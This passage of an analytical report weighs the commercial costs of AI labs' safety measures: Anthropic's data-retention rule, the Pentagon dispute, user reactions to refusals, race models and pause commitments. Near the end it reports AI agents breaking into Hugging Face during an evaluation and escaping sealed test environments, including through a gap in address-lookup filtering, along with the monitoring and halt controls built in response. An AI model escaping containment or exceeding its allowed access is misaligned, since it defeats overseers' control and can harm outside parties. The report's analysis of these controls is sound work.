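EFS keeps the part of the safeguard that Anthropic had argued for most strongly. Automated systems still examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological misuse and stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they produce what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team then investigates.

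Anthropic gave up its own reviewers' access to the text. This probably matters little when an outsider has stolen a login or an employee is misusing the company's account, because the company wants to catch that person and knows better than Anthropic what its normal work looks like. It matters a lot when the company itself is misusing the model, because the alert then goes to the culprits. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should keep out most front companies, but a criminal group that passed the eligibility check would receive a warning each time the system detected its misuse.

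An attacker could also spread work across accounts at several companies. When Anthropic held all the stored data, it could look for links between those accounts. With EFS, each company's text sits in its own cloud account, possibly under its own keys. Anthropic didn't explain in its September announcement whether the automated system can connect activity across companies. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raises the more basic problem that neither lab had published an independent audit of its design. It also points out that software has to unlock the text to scan it, even if no employee can see the result.

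The temporary exemption is a bigger concession than EFS. From September 1 until they move to EFS, eligible customers can use Fable without storing anything, which leaves Anthropic with only its real-time classifiers and those classifiers' retained results. EFS didn't reach public beta until almost twelve weeks after September 1. The customers who had objected most were exempt from the safeguard for about as long as it had originally been in force, and those still waiting for EFS have been exempt for longer.

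Anthropic evidently judged that it could accept this temporarily. The exempt companies are mostly large, known organisations with their own security teams, so they may be among the least likely to misuse a model deliberately. But their logins are valuable to criminals, and Anthropic had cited credential theft as one reason for storing the data.

### How much did the rule cost Anthropic?

The ideal test would compare Fable purchases by former ZDR customers with purchases by similar companies whose data Anthropic already stored. Both groups faced the same prices, classifiers and June suspension, so a difference between them would probably come from the retention rule. Anthropic has the records to make this comparison but hasn't published one.

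Fable's overall sales can't show how compulsory data retention affected demand, because other factors could also have affected them. At launch the model cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and it was then unavailable for 19 days of the twelve weeks. GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's own Opus 5 both came out in July at much lower prices, and Opus 5 overtook Fable in business spending after its release at the end of the month. Analysts and investors in 赵's article attribute Fable's weak sales mainly to its price and to older models being good enough for most work.

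A rough calculation supports them. Fable took about 11% of what Ramp's businesses spent on Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's flagship took about 23% of what they spent on OpenAI's. If the retention rule barred a share *b* of the spending on Anthropic, and the barred customers would otherwise have bought Fable as readily as everyone else, then without the rule Fable's share would have been

$$\frac{11.4\%}{1-b}$$

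At *b* = 10%, that is 12.7%. The rule would account for the whole gap with OpenAI's flagship only if it had barred half of all spending. That is hard to believe, because the sample is mostly startups and technology firms, and most of them probably never negotiated ZDR. The rule could have mattered much more among banks and hospitals, which Ramp's data barely cover.

Individual companies' decisions are better evidence that the rule had some effect. Microsoft restricted Fable on June 10, before the government intervened and before GPT-5.6 or Opus 5 existed. It left the other Claude models available, so it can't have been reacting to Anthropic in general. Palantir chose GPT-6 Astra, which had the same list price per token as Fable, so a cheaper rival doesn't explain its decision.

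The ZDR exemption's effect on demand is hard to isolate because Anthropic made other changes around the same time. On the day it announced the exemption, it also released Fable 5.1, a better model with fewer false alarms. It also cut the price of reusing cached input by 75%, which made typical workloads about 25% cheaper. If a company started buying Fable that month, any of these changes could have been the reason.

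Anthropic's share of business customers kept rising throughout, from 42.4% in June to 44.8% in October by Ramp's count. This is good evidence that the rule didn't drive businesses away from Anthropic in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence about Fable, because a company that refused the new terms and stayed on Opus still counts as a customer, as would Microsoft or Nvidia.

Anthropic changed the rule within twelve weeks, even though few customers seem to have left over it. The companies that objected included some of the largest potential buyers of its most expensive model, and they could decline to upgrade. Anthropic gave them the control over storage and review that they asked for, but kept the automated monitoring that could be made to work without Anthropic holding its own copy of the data.

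Anthropic might have avoided the dispute by finishing EFS before it launched Fable. But EFS didn't reach public beta until almost 24 weeks after the launch, and if Fable had been delayed that long, it would probably have lost its lead over open-weight models. Imposing an unpopular rule and then softening it probably hurt Anthropic less than delaying the model would have, although it gave customers such as Palantir a reason to distrust the company's next promise.

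## Do usage restrictions lose customers or win them?

Anthropic wanted banks and hospitals to buy Fable but lost some of their business as a side effect of its retention rule. A lab that restricts usage turns work away on purpose, so it is certain to lose some revenue. It is uncertain whether other buyers will make up for the loss.

The argument against restrictions is that a customer whose use is forbidden will buy from a rival with looser terms and go ahead anyway. The rival can then spend the money on better models, and the lab that refused loses its say in how the customer uses AI. If this happens often enough, the least scrupulous labs end up with the market.

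Usage restrictions may win customers by giving them evidence of a lab's intentions, which they can't inspect directly. Any lab can claim to be careful, but one that didn't mean it would be unlikely to turn down a large contract. Economists call such a refusal a costly signal. A hospital choosing a supplier for its patient records might reasonably trust a lab that has already given up revenue to keep a promise, and might pay more for its models. In that case, the lost revenue helps attract customers, as spending on advertising would.

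### What the Pentagon demanded

The most expensive test so far involved the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, states that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and that Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements with the same ceiling, according to Anthropic's complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*. But Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems.

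That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive publicly refused to drop these two on February 26, 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He also pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a contract allowing all lawful uses would have allowed some of what he objected to.

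Two days earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, though the department would keep using Claude for up to six months while it moved to another supplier.

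The two sides were fighting over a contractual promise to follow the two restrictions, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't change or switch off a model once the department had it.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic sued on March 9, and its executives gave the court estimates of the damage. Most of the figures below come from Republic World's summary of their declarations, *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*.

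| Business at risk | Amount | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million a year | The refusal itself |
| All public-sector business expected in 2026 | More than $500 million a year | The ban on other agencies and contractors |
| A partner's deployment at the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million of anticipated revenue | The ban |
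| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | Fear of the government |
| One contract that the customer paused | $15 million | Fear of the government |
| One fintech company's contract | Cut from $10 million to $5 million | Fear of the government |
| The whole company in 2026 | "Multiple billions" | All of these |

The rows overlap and can't be added up. The causes are an interpretation, but they matter for judging usage restrictions in general. An ordinary customer who dislikes a restriction doesn't buy. By that standard, Anthropic's refusal put a little over $150 million a year at risk, or about 0.3% of its $47 billion annualized revenue in May. Nearly everything else came from a customer with the power to punish its supplier, which few customers have.

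The larger estimates also deserve caution because Anthropic was asking a judge for an emergency order and had to show serious harm. Four days before Anthropic sued, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label didn't affect the vast majority of them, since it covered only Claude's use as a direct part of contracts with the department. The two positions are compatible if many customers feared a ban that didn't legally apply to them. More than 100 business customers did contact Anthropic with doubts, and the fintech company cited the Pentagon situation when it halved its contract.

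Most of the feared loss seems not to have happened. The judge suspended the government's measures on March 26, and Anthropic earned roughly $33 billion in the first nine months of the year. Still, nobody can say how much it would have earned without the dispute.

The courts disagree about whether the restriction caused the punishment. In August, the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. If so, a lab that quietly insisted on the same terms might have lost only the contract. But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second Pentagon designation, issued under a different law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. On that reading,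 the restriction itself exposed Anthropic to the ban.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The second designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, so the cost could still rise.

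### The rival that took the work

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ChatGPT would effectively replace Claude in classified settings. This is what we would expect if usage restrictions lose customers.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's terms were looser. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause allowing use "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, and says this lets it check that the department respects the limits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* quotes OpenAI's claim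 that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's.

Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater" in a staff memo that the government later cited in court. He had a point about the contract, because a ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't restrict legal surveillance. But Anthropic's stricter wording came with no means of detecting a violation, which supports OpenAI's argument about enforcement. An outsider can't tell which arrangement would stop more misuse without knowing how OpenAI's monitoring works on a classified system and what OpenAI would do if it found a problem.

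Anthropic's refusal may have had some effect even on the work it lost. OpenAI had to defend its deal in public and did so by describing the deal's limits. It also said it had asked the government to offer the same terms to every lab.

### Downloads and business customers

Consumers reacted to the dispute almost immediately. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, used estimates from the app analytics company Sensor Tower to follow the two apps in the US:

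| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, February 28 | Up 295% in a day |
| One-star App Store reviews of ChatGPT, February 28 | Up 775% in a day |
| Claude downloads, February 27 and 28 | Up 37%, then another 51% |
| Claude's in-app subscription revenue, February 27 and 28 | Up 28%, then another 25% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and its subscription revenue through the app rose by 60%. On March 2, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time.

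These percentages are so large partly because they start from small numbers. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times larger than Claude's. ChatGPT's US daily users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but according to Lee, they were only 2% below the previous week, so at least some of that drop was probably an ordinary weekend dip.

Claude was also rising in the app rankings before the dispute came to a head. It ranked 124th among free iPhone apps on January 28 and 42nd on February 8. According to an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, it had been in the top ten nearly every day since then, though in Lee's data it was more than 20 places below first on February 22. KQ2, a local news site, also attributes the attention to updates to Claude that had alarmed investors in software companies and to a Super Bowl advertisement mocking OpenAI. Fortune (2026)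 reported that free users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled. Most of that period came before the ban, so the dispute can't explain all of the growth.

To replace $150 million a year at $20 a month, Anthropic would need 625,000 extra subscribers who stayed for a full year, even before Apple and Google took their share of app payments. AI companies lose more than half of their paying consumers every year, so Anthropic would also have to keep replacing subscribers who left. A surge of this size could plausibly cover the lost Pentagon contracts for a while, but Anthropic hasn't published how many of the new users paid or how long they stayed.

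Businesses matter more to Anthropic's revenue, but their reaction is harder to see. Ramp reports that Anthropic's share of American businesses rose by a record 4.9 percentage points in February, nearly all of it before the break on the 27th. In March, the first full month after the ban, it rose by 6.3 points, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*. If February's pace would otherwise have continued, the dispute added at most a net 1.4 points or so, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's gain between January and April. If growth was speeding up anyway, the dispute may have added nothing. The gain from sympathetic buyers could also have been larger than 1.4 points, because the ban drove some other customers away in the same month.

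OpenAI's share of businesses stayed within a point of its February level in March, when the consumer backlash peaked. It fell by 2.9 points in April, according to Kharazian's figures. The drop might be a delayed reaction from companies that needed a month to change suppliers, but a company angry about the Pentagon deal could have cancelled a monthly subscription in March. Ramp's sample also contains many startups and few of the defence contractors who had the most to fear, so it is more likely to show customers gained through admiration than customers lost through fear.

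### Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic already didn't sell in China, and in September 2025 it also stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. Amodei wrote in his February statement that the company had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

That is probably more than the Pentagon contracts were worth in a year, although Amodei didn't say what period the sum covered or whether it was actual or expected revenue. There is no independent estimate, and he had a reason to choose a large figure because he was defending Anthropic's patriotism to a government that had threatened the company.

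The exclusion is close to a pure loss in terms of the earlier calculation. Customers who objected to data retention could stay on Opus, but a Chinese-owned company couldn't keep any Claude model. Its obvious replacements were Chinese open-weight models, which were already good and very cheap. Some of the lost revenue therefore probably went to Anthropic's least restricted competitors, though a company that just downloads a model pays its developer nothing.

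There is little sign that the exclusion won customers elsewhere. The Pentagon should have valued it more than any other buyer, since it had itself designated some of the excluded firms as Chinese military companies, but five months later it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic may still have benefited in ways other than sales, such as by making it harder for Chinese labs to copy Claude's abilities. But that benefit would make the exclusion worth its cost even if no customer noticed it.

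### Selling only to vetted buyers

Anthropic began limiting Mythos to vetted organisations on April 7, 2026, under the name Project Glasswing. OpenAI has run a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February 2026. Security workers who verify their identity get fewer refusals from OpenAI's models.

Vetting customers can keep sales that a blanket rule would lose, because it lets a lab allow some customers uses that it refuses to others. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners arranged access better suited to the agency's work. Anthropic went further for the military, and by January 2026 its policy for Pentagon partners permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, both of which its commercial policy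 restricted.

The value of those sales depends on how quickly the lab approves buyers. In a hypothetical case, a model has a six-month lead in security work, and buyers would pay $100 million for it over that time. If the lab approves 80% of them after a three-month wait, it earns $40 million. Approving the same 80% in two weeks would bring in about $73 million. Anthropic's long approval waits for biologists in 2026 were therefore an expensive part of its safeguards, at least if those buyers could go elsewhere.

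A security firm that fails a lab's vetting has fewer alternatives than the Pentagon had, because both leading labs vet users for some security work and open-weight models are six to seven months behind in this field. Vetting is therefore one of the restrictions least likely to send business to a laxer rival, as long as both labs keep vetting and open-weight models stay that far behind.

Mythos also brought Anthropic back into contact with the government that had banned it. The company briefed senior officials before releasing the model to outsiders. On April 17, seven weeks after the ban, Amodei talked with White House officials about working together. According to news reports from around that time, cited by the district court, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. The judge had suspended the ban by then, so the agencies were free to use the model, but they could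 also have chosen other labs. The most likely attraction was the model's ability to find security flaws. Anthropic did some of this work for national security customers for free, so it may have gained more influence than revenue.

### How users react to refusals

More people have had a model refuse a request than follow a lab's contracts. In the largest study of their preferences, Stefan Pasch in 2025 analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, reports that models won only 8% of comparisons when they refused on ethical grounds, against 36% when they responded normally.

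Pasch's figures don't separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the kind of question that prompts it. Voting is also free, and a person who prefers the other answer won't necessarily cancel a subscription. Some voters may have been testing whether they could get a model to misbehave, and a refusal would annoy them by preventing that, as the lab intended.

Kireyev looked at behaviour instead. His method relies on the randomness in how models write answers, which means that the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. He collected real conversations with 15 models and compared users who got a refusal with users who sent a nearly identical prompt and got an answer. The quantity he estimated is

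$$\tau = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1]$$

where T = 1 means that the model refused the first request. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the same for an answer. So τ is the change in the chance that a user continues, among the conversations in which the model did refuse.

Thirteen sets of conversations were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by a statistically significant 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and smaller for each of the next two versions, at 13.4 and then 9.8 points.

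Users of Koala, a small open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than other users were, but only about 3 points less likely once Kireyev compared them with users who had sent similar prompts. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the answer is. Raw figures on customers who quit after a refusal could therefore exaggerate the damage several times over, and the same may be true of the votes Pasch studied.

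The effect of a refusal also depends on who the users are. A refusal by GPT-4o led to a 7.6-point drop in a sample of general traffic but only a 2.9-point drop in a sample chosen to contain more risky prompts. With GPT-3.5, users in the risky sample seemed slightly more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Of their follow-up messages that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the request. If this pattern holds generally, refusals discourage ordinary users more than determined ones.

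Anthropic's weapons classifiers refuse about 0.05% of requests. Even if each refusal had the 17.4-point effect of one from the original GPT-4, only about one conversation in 11,500 would end early as a result. If, much more pessimistically, every session with a fallback at Fable's launch was as discouraging as one of those GPT-4 refusals, fewer than 1% of sessions would end early. These averages are weak evidence of how a security company that meets a fallback every day would react, and Kireyev didn't measure whether anyone closed an account. The models he studied are also old, and his users were mostly enthusiasts and testers.

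Users' reactions also depend on how a model refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment with about 480 people, found that users reacted worst to a flat refusal and least badly to partial compliance, where the model helps with the safe part of a request. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the model's behaviour, while the user's intent explained almost none. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were even less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Refusals didn't significantly change what people thought of the model's other answers.

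Anthropic's fallback to Opus is closer to partial compliance than to a flat refusal, since the user still gets an answer and is told that the model changed. That should make it less annoying than the systems in these studies, provided the weaker model can handle the request.

All of this research measures how much a safeguard burdens the person it interrupts. Nobody appears to have measured how much extra customers would pay for a safer model. The people who moved from ChatGPT to Claude in March don't show this either, because both standard subscriptions cost $20 a month, and people who prefer Anthropic at an equal price may not pay more for it.

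### After the Hugging Face break-in

If buyers pay for safety, they should also punish failures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yet according to Ramp, the share of businesses paying OpenAI rose by 0.23 percentage points that month, to 39.7%, and by another 0.09 points in August.

These numbers do rule out a mass departure. If even one in 20 of OpenAI's business customers had left because of the break-in, its share would have fallen by about two points unless new customers had replaced nearly all of them at once. But the numbers could easily hide smaller effects. August's rise was a net gain of only about 75 businesses in a sample of about 80,000, and the index would miss a company that kept its subscription but moved most of its work elsewhere.

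OpenAI was also making its products more attractive at the time, with the GPT-5.6 launch and the July price cuts, so it might have grown faster without the break-in. Customers had little reason to think the break-in would affect them directly, since it happened in OpenAI's own testing and not in a product they used. A failure that leaked customers' files would be a much harder test of whether they would stay.

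Buyers didn't have an obviously safer lab to move to either, since Anthropic reported incidents of its own on July 30. Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 1.1 points in July to 0.34 in August. It outgrew OpenAI by about 0.9 points in July but only 0.25 in August, and that gap would probably have widened if worried customers were moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. But price cuts, new models and summer holidays in the same two months could have affected growth, so this is weak evidence too.

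Consumers deleted ChatGPT in large numbers in February over a contract OpenAI had chosen to sign, but businesses showed no visible reaction to a security failure. Consumers can leave in a minute and may care what a company stands for. A business has to find a replacement that can do the work, and its managers may think a similar accident could happen at any lab.

### Safety or better coding tools?

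The cautious image Anthropic has presented can't easily explain its rapid growth, because that image hardly changed as the company grew. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company devoted to safety, and its public image was much the same in early 2025, when only about 4% of Ramp's businesses paid for its models. By April 2026, that share was more than eight times as high.

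Anthropic's coding products did change. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* traces the company's growth to engineers and other early adopters, who brought Claude into their companies before other employees used it. By February, before most of these buyers could have heard about the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic was already winning about 70% of first-time purchases in which a business chose between it and OpenAI. Engineering teams still account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Buyers weren't avoiding less cautious labs either. xAI, which has a weaker reputation for safety than Anthropic or OpenAI, gained 0.94 percentage points in July to reach 4% of businesses, its fastest growth in a year.

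Even the Pentagon's behaviour fits this explanation. During the dispute, one official explained why the department was still negotiating: "The problem for these guys is they are that good." On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter confirming its designation, a senior official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. A lab with a mediocre model would have found it harder to insist on its terms.

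The two explanations partly overlap. A coding agent that follows instructions and reports its mistakes honestly is safer and more useful, and some of the same training may produce both benefits. A reputation for safety may also help a good product win approval from a bank's risk committee, though it couldn't sell a bad one. Both could be true even if buyers won't pay extra for restrictions on what they can do.

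The evidence supports a modest version of the trust argument. Refusing the Pentagon contract brought Anthropic a burst of consumer goodwill and perhaps some business customers, and the direct loss was small for a company growing so quickly. But the goodwill didn't protect it from price competition for long. By October, businesses' token spending was growing about four times as fast at OpenAI, which had signed the contract, as at Anthropic.

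## Which voluntary safety measures survive competition?

Customers seldom reward a lab for caution, so a lab deciding whether to keep a voluntary safeguard has to think mostly about its rivals. The lab loses little if they match the safeguard, but it may fall behind in sales or research if they don't. Two papers from before ChatGPT analyzed what labs should do in this position, and events in 2025 and 2026 provide a rough test of both.

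### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

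A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, and its AI would then work with about that probability. If it accepts defeat instead, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI works. It therefore accepts defeat as long as

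$$s(1-e) \ge s - \Delta, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%.

The paper's formulas also cover teams that know only their own capability, or not even that. With µ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

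| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These results are not forecasts, since no one can measure µ or *e* for a real lab, but the pattern is still informative. Rivalry and extra competitors make the race more dangerous. Knowing who is ahead does too, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions.

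### The cooperation argument

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that sales, reputation, lawsuits and regulation give companies commercial reasons to be careful. They argue that these reasons are weaker for AI than for products such as medicines, because buyers can't inspect a model and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Competition weakens them further by making speed more valuable. All the companies may then cut safety, even though each would prefer that none did.

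Whether a company stays careful depends on four payoffs: A if both it and its rival are careful, B if only it is, C if only the rival is, and D if neither is. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful pays when

$$pA + (1-p)B > pC + (1-p)D$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 2 if only it is careful, 8 if only its rival is careful, and 5 if neither is. It should then be careful only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will be. If being careful alone brings 4 instead of 2, it needs to be only about 33% sure. But if being careless while its rival is careful brings 11, no amount of trust is enough. Askell and colleagues list five things that help companies cooperate: more trust, more to gain from joint care, less to lose from being careful alone, less to gain from cheating, and more to lose if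 everyone is careless.

The two papers differ in their assumptions, and so in what they predict for a lab that is only a few months ahead:

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Askell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of safety | Always slows the team down | Takes time and money, but may bring sales and prevent lawsuits |
| Leader's margin | Sets how much safety the leader can afford | A small margin makes cheating more tempting |
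| What rivals can see | Each other's capabilities, which usually adds danger | Each other's intentions and conduct, which can build trust |
| End of the race | One winner | Possibly none, with companies always trying to stay ahead |
| Prediction for a lead of a few months | The lab delays for safety by less than its lead | The lab keeps safeguards that are cheap or that rivals match, and drops costly ones that they don't |

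Both papers assume that being first is an advantage, though Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better. In the 2026 market, the advantage is brief. The average frontier model stays on top for about six weeks, so a lab that trails in one round of releases can lead in the next. That should make labs more willing to risk falling behind for the sake of safety than the race model implies. This would change if AI sped up AI research so much that a lead of a few weeks kept growing.

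### Promises to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained the best-known voluntary promise in the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what its rivals did, if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic dropped this promise on February 24, 2026. In line with Askell and colleagues' reasoning, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

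In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave two more reasons. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and the US government had become less interested in regulation. The company also distinguished the protections it had already built, which it could implement alone "at reasonable costs", from those it would need for more dangerous models. As an example of the second kind, it cited a RAND report saying that the highest standard of protection against theft by governments is "currently not possible".

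The promise had cost Anthropic little by the time the company dropped it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have paused under it in 29 months, and probably few customers chose a model because of it. The promise was hard to keep because its future cost had no limit. Two days after dropping it, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but it could estimate the direct cost of that refusal at a little over $150 million a year.

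In the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it will delay only until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". This is close to what the race model predicts, and with rivals usually weeks behind, the condition will rarely hold. In the second, every competitor with such a model has shown that it can contain catastrophic risks, and Anthropic will match them. This promise no longer applies if even one of those competitors has not shown that it can.

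Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word by making the change, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. The critics have a point, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that happened. But Anthropic's argument about rivals is also reasonable, because if it alone had paused for six months, OpenAI or Google would probably have taken the lead without their models becoming any safer.

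OpenAI had included a similar exception in its *Preparedness Framework* ten months earlier, in April 2025. The framework requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development too for one with "Critical" capability. But OpenAI said it might adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

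Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The clause might discourage rivals from cutting safeguards if they believe OpenAI would follow. But its trigger looks easy to meet, because developers of open-weight models can't keep classifiers on the copies people download. Any such model that reaches the High threshold is arguably a risky system released without comparable safeguards.

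OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. By August 2026 it was tightening its safeguards and rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, although it had never promised to pause as explicitly as Anthropic had. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the earlier pause happened because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical hacking ability. For two weeks, the company halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

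On September 20, an agent in a sealed test environment exploited a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups to reach an outside chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its newest models, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). OpenAI resumed the work on October 1, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

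Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much money and time this took. The company says the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. In September, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported the chief executive's view that the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, so customers saw no disruption. If each day of pause delays the next model by a day, OpenAI loses 11 days, about a quarter of the time an average frontier model spends on top, which is substantial but recoverable.

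OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity. If some of the idle training chips could serve customers, OpenAI gave up less by pausing than it seems. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, so the shortage is a poor explanation for the pause, though it may have made the decision easier.

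The pauses ended, but many of the controls that OpenAI built during them remain. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high because a cluster also does other work. OpenAI told The Register that it wouldn't pass the cost directly to customers. If monitoring customers' use also added 20% to serving costs, absorbing the increase would reduce a lab's gross profit by 3.5% when serving costs are 15% of the price, and by 13% when they are 40%.

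Anthropic initially declined to make a similar pause, saying its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, Axios reported in August. But its agents also escaped from test environments, and by late September it had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报.

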